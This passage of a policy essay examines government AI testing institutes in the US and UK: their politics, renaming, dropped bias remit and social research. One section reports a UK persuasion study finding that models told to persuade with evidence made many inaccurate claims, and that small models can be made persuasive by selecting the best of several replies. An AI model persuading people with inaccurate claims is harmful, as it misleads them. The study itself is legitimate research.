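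The US Commerce and State Departments hosted the network's first meeting in San Francisco on 20 November 2024 to agree on priorities. By July 2025 members had run a joint test of AI agents that covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. They used it mainly to learn how to test agents, and its findings concern methods more than the safety of any particular model.

In December 2025 the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They dropped the word "safety", as the British and American institutes had already done in their own names. The new name fairly describes what the members do. In early 2026 they published a list of key practices and open questions in evaluating AI, and they met in Seoul that July to extend it, according to UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*.

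If institutes agree on methods, a small country can rely on a large one's results. But each government still decides for itself what to do about a dangerous result.

Pairs of countries have produced more. The UK and the US agreed in April 2024 to test models together and to share research and access. That November they published a report on their joint pre-deployment tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and in December they published one on OpenAI's o1. The Kimi K3 assessment continued the partnership. In May and June 2026 the UK institute announced an agreement with its Australian counterpart, and the UK issued a joint statement with Germany.

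The institutes' most widely useful product may be Inspect, a software framework for running evaluations that the UK institute released free of charge in 2024. The US institute used it to run ExploitBench on GLM-5.2. Shared tools like this reduce the duplication that Araujo and colleagues worried about. They also suggested that each institute specialise, with Japan working on the governance of computing hardware, for example.

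### How far the institutes depend on politics

The US institute's lack of regulatory powers has made it easy to push aside, although Araujo and colleagues had expected that not having them would spare the institutes political trouble.

In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established the US AI Safety Institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its mission is now to be "industry's primary point of contact" in government for testing. It concentrates on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also compares American and foreign AI systems, and is to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The new mission partly addresses critics' complaint that a focus on safety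 would harm competitiveness.

The institute kept testing models after the change. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek lagged behind American ones in performance and security, and that their censorship could be a risk to users. Interest in testing grew again in spring 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos Preview did much better than earlier models in simulated cyberattacks. By May the institute had its five agreements with developers. The taskforce it led on national security testing had grown to more than 10 agencies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

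The interest did not bring the institute much influence. In April the White House had removed the institute's new head, Collin Burns, after four days, partly because he had worked at Anthropic. In June the government used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, the strongest action any government has taken against a frontier model. The institute seems to have tested the model only days before. Transformer reports that senior officials and business leaders fought over the decision and that the tests apparently had little effect on it.

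President Trump's executive order of 2 June gave important work to other agencies. According to Senator Budd's office (2026), the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency were to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of advanced models. The head of the NSA would decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was restricting the institute, and the reports said it had to stop publishing its findings.

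Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to two White House officials on 26 June to object. He supported the NSA's involvement but argued that open findings help other researchers and that the institute had shown the public the weaknesses of Chinese models. He asked the White House to let the institute publish "to the extent possible".

Three weeks later, on 17 July, the institute released its assessment of GLM-5.2, and the joint report on Kimi K3 followed within a week. It has since published advice on preparing for incidents during training and testing, the draft guidance on uplift, and an assessment of another Chinese model, GLM-5.3. ABC News's claim on 8 November that the institute "has stopped publishing its research" is therefore too sweeping.

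But only some kinds of publication have resumed. All three models assessed since June are Chinese, and American models appear in the reports only for comparison. NIST's news list for the institute shows no separate assessment of an American model after the joint report on o1 in December 2024, so public reporting on American models seems to have stopped well before the reported order. Findings on censorship have also stopped appearing. Khanna complained in August that the institute no longer published them, although the administration's own AI Action Plan had asked for such work. The GLM-5.2 report supports his complaint, since it covers capabilities, cyber skills, security and safeguards but has no section on censorship.

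By then the institute had lost another director, Chris Fall, who resigned in July after three months. The head of NIST took over temporarily. In October the institute was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, using the president's preferred term for AI. The administration was also planning to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), and staff were informally asked to report there. Some critics fear the White House will alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the institute more prominence and money.

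On 25 June the House science committee advanced a bill to establish the institute in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer says the bill would also raise the institute's funding to $20 million. The bill would make it harder for an administration to abolish the institute, but companies and other agencies could still ignore its advice.

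The UK institute moved to the Cabinet Office in July 2026, which brought it closer to political power as well, since that department supports the prime minister. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. According to Transformer, the institute contributes to regulation and works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and it appears to have more influence across government than its American counterpart. So far, being closer to ministers has not stopped it from speaking publicly. In the months after the move, it published its incident report, an investigation of what had gone wrong and critical findings about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But it has no regulatory powers, so its influence depends on ministers wanting to hear from it.

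## Does the focus on testing push aside ethical and social questions?

Critics say the institutes study the wrong harms, test models when much of the harm comes from how people use them, and let technical staff settle questions of value without asking the public. Critics had raised all three complaints by the end of 2023. The best evidence on them comes from the UK institute, which began with a promise to study bias and dropped it in February 2025.

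### How bias left the remit

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals published an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. The campaign group Connected by Data, the Trades Union Congress and Open Rights Group coordinated the letter, and the signatories included Amnesty International, the American union federation AFL-CIO and the AI Now Institute, a US research group critical of the AI industry. Cantwell-Corn (2023), in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*, quotes the letter at length. The signatories called the summit "a closed door event" and said it was preoccupied with remote risks while people were already losing their jobs because of an algorithm's decision or being unfairly assessed for loans because of their postcode. They thought that work on present harms would lay the foundations for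 managing future risks, which they didn't ask the government to ignore.

This criticism of the summit was fair, but at first it seemed too pessimistic about the institute. Four days earlier, Sunak had promised that the new body would look at social harms such as bias (UK government, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, 2023), and the founding paper kept them in the institute's remit. Meyer (2025) pointed out in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that the institute even invited grant applications on such subjects.

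On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech", according to the government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. In the release, Kyle said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that its focus "from the start has been on security". Security was probably the larger part of the work from the beginning, but Hogarth's claim is hard to reconcile with the founding paper. Kyle's assurance makes sense only if the institute was already doing little about bias.

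Ten days later Kyle (2025) explained the decision in a letter to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science and technology committee. He wrote that the change brought the institute "into line with public expectations", but cited no evidence of what the public expected. He said his department was dealing with bias through a grant scheme called the Fairness Innovation Challenge and through its work on AI assurance, meaning ways for organisations to check the AI systems they build or buy. In a statement to Parliament the same day, Kyle (2025) added that the institute's work did not centre on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination".

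The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies data and AI, as "deeply concerned". He said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for these harms. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at AI Now, welcomed signs that the institute might examine the dangers of using frontier AI in defence, but feared that superficial checks would give such systems "a clean chit before they are ready". She wanted evaluators insulated from partnerships with industry. The government had announced the institute's new name together with an agreement to explore using Anthropic's models in public services. Another government unit had negotiated the agreement, but the institute tests Anthropic's models.

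Meyer saw the renaming as part of a move towards the Trump administration, since the UK and the US had both refused to sign a declaration at the Paris AI summit that week. The timing is consistent with that view, though the UK government gave other reasons for not signing.

### Who looks at bias in 2026?

Kyle's reply to the critics relied on other parts of government to do the work. The Fairness Innovation Challenge ended in March 2025, the month after his letter. It paid just over £465,000 to four projects, according to *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025), published by Kyle's department, DSIT. All four projects found some bias in the systems they examined.

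One of them tested language models for bias in recruitment. The company Coefficient Systems generated near-identical CVs, gave them names associated with different ethnic groups and genders, and had nine models rank them for four jobs, repeating each ranking 200 times. One model favoured Black candidates and women for a human resources job, but Asian candidates and men for a senior software job. Averaging the results across jobs could have hidden both effects. The UK institute could run a similar experiment, since this one was cheap, repeatable and used general-purpose language models.

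The assurance work had moved to another unit before Kyle wrote his letter. In July 2026 the government abolished the department and divided its responsibilities among three others, according to the UK government's *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*. The Institute for Government, a think tank, warned that the reorganisation would cause uncertainty and a loss of focus.

The Government Digital Service still works on ethics in the public sector. Its *Guidance for AI adoption* scheduled an interactive version of its ethics framework and new advice on buying AI for April 2026. Jeni Tennison, who chairs the service's Responsible AI Advisory Panel, also runs Connected by Data, so one of the groups behind the 2023 letter now has a say in how government uses AI. Equality law still applies when an employer or a bank uses an algorithm. But it is unclear whether any public body routinely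 tests widely used commercial models for bias, and the critics of 2023 were right to worry about that.

### The case for a narrow remit

Supporters of a narrow remit say that different problems need different bodies. *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024) quotes the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky: "AI extinction risk and AI bias risk are different risks". Albergotti compared an AI safety body with the US agency for workplace safety, which would do its job worse if it also had to prevent discrimination, retrain laid-off workers and cut carbon emissions. The comparison is persuasive about skills, because someone who can judge a laboratory protocol may know nothing about lending.

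One person at a meeting of the US National AI Advisory Committee worried that conservatives would see all AI safety as "woke AI" if it covered content moderation as well as bioweapons. Alondra Nelson, who had led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, disagreed. She told Albergotti that safety research had always had a broad scope and that the UK had tried to narrow it. She also thought that work on young people's mental health, the surveillance of workers and fraud against older people had some support in both parties.

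Events since then support each side a little. The Trump administration narrowed the US institute's mission, but the institute still lost influence in 2026. The UK institute has survived a change of governing party and another change of prime minister. Its remit may have helped, but so may its budget and its usefulness to ministers. The argument for dividing the labour also depends on how well ethical and social questions are handled elsewhere, and the UK's arrangements for that have been weak.

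### The social research that continued

The UK institute continued to study society after it stopped studying bias. Its largest published social study began in December 2024, before the renaming, and *Science* published the results a year later. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. The team included institute staff and academics from four universities.

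Participants rated their agreement with a political position on a scale from 0 to 100, then discussed it with one of 19 AI models. The researchers had told the model which side to argue. Participants then rated their agreement again, and the researchers compared the average with that of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The experiments covered 707 issues, and a typical conversation lasted nine minutes.

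Tailoring arguments to each person, which many people fear will make AI persuasive, added less than half a point on average. Post-training, the tuning a developer does after a model's initial training, mattered more. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that differed only in post-training were about 3.5 points apart. By comparison, the researchers estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power would add about 1.6 points. They also made a small open model roughly as persuasive as the older GPT-4o by having a second model choose the most convincing of at least 12 replies at each turn. People with modest resources could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without going through a large company and its safeguards.

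The most effective instruction was to use facts and evidence, which moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be persuasive. But when the newer GPT-4o had this instruction, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% otherwise. The false claims may not be what persuaded people, because a model told to invent information made more of them without becoming significantly more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot with every setting chosen for persuasion would move opinion by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

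At least a third of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later. But the participants were paid, and the experiments did not measure how many people would choose to spend nine minutes arguing about politics with a chatbot. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* includes some evidence on ordinary use. In a survey of nearly 2,500 voters, 32% of chatbot users, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters, said they had used AI to look into election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. A related trial, also in the report, found that AI and ordinary internet searches improved people's political knowledge by almost the same amount. The report notes that other studies have found more misinformation.

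The same report covers emotional reliance on AI. In a representative survey of 2,028 people in the UK, 33% had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction in the past year, 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. The executive summary says "over a third", slightly more than the survey found. These figures measure use, not harm, and 4% of the sample is about 80 people.

The institute looked for signs of harm in an online forum for users of Character.AI, a companion chatbot. The forum normally had about 33 posts an hour, and during one outage the rate rose more than thirtyfold. Many people described anxiety, poor sleep or other symptoms they compared to withdrawal. The posts are evidence that some users depend heavily on chatbots, but they can't be used to estimate how many, because the people most upset by an outage are the most likely to post.

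The UK AI Security Institute says it concentrates on social effects "closely coupled with capability progress" and leaves out more diffuse economic and environmental ones. That rule is sensible for a technical body, but it does not explain leaving out bias, because testing whether a model ranks Black and Asian applicants differently is at least as easy as testing whether it can change someone's vote.

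### Testing a model and testing its use

In *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), published in *Science* the summer before the Bletchley summit, Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson argued that the prevailing technical agenda was inadequate and that "only a sociotechnical approach" could limit the dangers of advanced AI. Such an approach examines an AI system together with the people, institutions and uses around it, so a wider choice of harms alone would not have satisfied them.

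The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) applied this argument to the UK institute. The Ada Lovelace researchers had talked to dozens of people who worked on evaluations, and concluded that nobody can test a model's safety "in a vacuum". We can judge a drug or a car engine because we know roughly how people will use it, but a model such as GPT-4 may end up in thousands of products. Developers can also change a model after the tests, and a small change may undo its safety features.

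In one Fairness Innovation Challenge project, King's College London examined a model that hospitals were piloting to predict cardiac arrest. Using more than 10,000 patient records, the team found that the model performed worse for people with short medical histories, including younger patients and emergency admissions. The hospital data also reflected an existing failure to identify cardiac arrest equally well in women and men. An institute that tests only general-purpose models would not find these faults.

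The complaint is less convincing for the institute's other work. The persuasion experiments studied people and models together, as did a study in which people without scientific training wrote laboratory protocols for recovering a virus. Compared with participants who had only the internet, those who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). These experiments took place under controlled conditions, but they measured more than what a model can do by itself.

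The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted the UK institute to work with sector regulators to develop tests for particular settings, perhaps starting with AI tools that civil servants were already trying out. It also wanted Parliament to give the UK institute and regulators the power to demand access to models and training data and to block unsafe releases. It said effective safety regulation usually costs over £100 million a year. That is more than the UK institute's entire budget, and the Ada Lovelace Institute said companies might have to pay through fees or levies.

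The argument about context directly supports working with regulators, but it gives weaker support for a power to block models. If a general model's safety depends on how people use it, a regulator has a stronger case for blocking a particular product, such as a voice-cloning service that fraudsters exploit, than for blocking the model itself. The exception would be a model that is dangerous in almost any setting where people can access it, which is the kind the UK institute was set up to find.

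### Who decides what counts as a harm?

Testing cannot settle some questions, even when it is done in context. DSIT acknowledges in its account of the Fairness Innovation Challenge that an organisation must define a fair outcome before it can detect an unfair one. An invented example shows why defining a fair outcome is difficult. A bank assesses 100 loan applicants from each of two groups. In group A, 50 would repay, and in group B, 20 would. If the bank's algorithm selects exactly those people, every applicant who would repay gets a loan, regardless of group, but the bank lends to 50% of group A and only 20% of group B.

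To lend to 35% of each group, the bank would have to refuse 15 people in group A who would repay and accept 15 in group B who would not. Statisticians call lending to the same share of each group statistical parity. Another standard, equal opportunity, requires the bank to approve the same share of the people in each group who would repay. An evaluator can calculate whether the bank meets either standard, but cannot determine by measurement which one it should meet.

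The persuasion study raises a similar question about whether a chatbot that changes someone's mind with a long list of true facts has manipulated or informed them. When Kyle called weapons and fraud "serious" risks and left bias to others, he made a judgement about whose harms deserve a specialist public body. Ministers are entitled to make such judgements, but he announced this one in a press release without public deliberation.

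Researchers have tried to bring the public into technical decisions. *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (Valenzuela and Harding, 2024) describes a project in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked a representative sample of about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. The public's rules differed significantly from the company's. A model trained on them performed as well as one trained on the company's rules and showed slightly less bias, which suggests that public input need not make a model worse. However, people at the workshop pointed out that keeping only rules with broad support may favour majorities. They also questioned, in connection with a similar Google DeepMind project, whether an AI company should run a democratic process at all.

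At the same workshop, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist at MIT, made the case for inclusion with an argument from technical safety research. If a system maximises a score that leaves out something people value, it will eventually sacrifice that thing to raise the score. When the score leaves out what one group cares about, that group can end up worse off than before. The proof relies on assumptions that may not hold for real systems, as audience members objected. But something similar could happen with testing, because developers can fix the weaknesses that evaluators report and may neglect those that nobody looks for.

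### What a council could add

An ethics council could help with these questions of value. In the earlier uplift example, a council could hear from the people who would bear the extra risk and then recommend how much is acceptable. It could also publish its reasons so that others could dispute them. It could not measure the uplift, find a flaw in the model's safeguards or make the company fix it. It would depend on the institute or the developers for facts about frontier models.

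Governments have recently created expert bodies to advise on their own use of AI. DSIT (2025) sought members that July for the Responsible AI Advisory Panel, which deals only with the government's own AI. Its members can challenge officials and ministers directly, and it publishes summaries of its meetings. New Zealand also appointed a panel, which helps public agencies adopt AI responsibly. The government's chief digital officer directs it, according to the New Zealand government's *Government Chief Digital Officer appoints AI Expert Advisory Panel*. Neither panel's job is to decide what risks from frontier models the public should accept. Extending the British panel's remit to cover those risks would be awkward, because the panel and the institute now belong to different departments.

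Wendy Hall's 2023 proposal for an independent council alongside the testing body would come closer to filling the gap. Merging ethics and safety work more closely has critics on both sides. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, warned campaigners against accepting "safety" as the label for everything they care about. He feared they would get audits and risk assessments but lose the chance to challenge mass data collection or the declining power of workers. Yudkowsky, by contrast, suspected that people concerned with bias wanted to broaden the word to end work on extinction. Both objections are about what "safety" should mean, but they count more against putting ethicists inside an institute than against a separate council.

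A separate council would still have to decide whom to listen to. Marie-Therese Png, an Oxford researcher at the Stanford workshop, argued that consulting only a technology's current users is too narrow, because AI may affect communities that do not have it yet. She acknowledged that it is unclear who can speak for people who have little power now. The discussion also raised the risk that long consultations would delay justice. Appointing a council of experts would not by itself solve these problems, and the council would need time and money to hear from people outside the usual circle of academics, companies and campaign groups.
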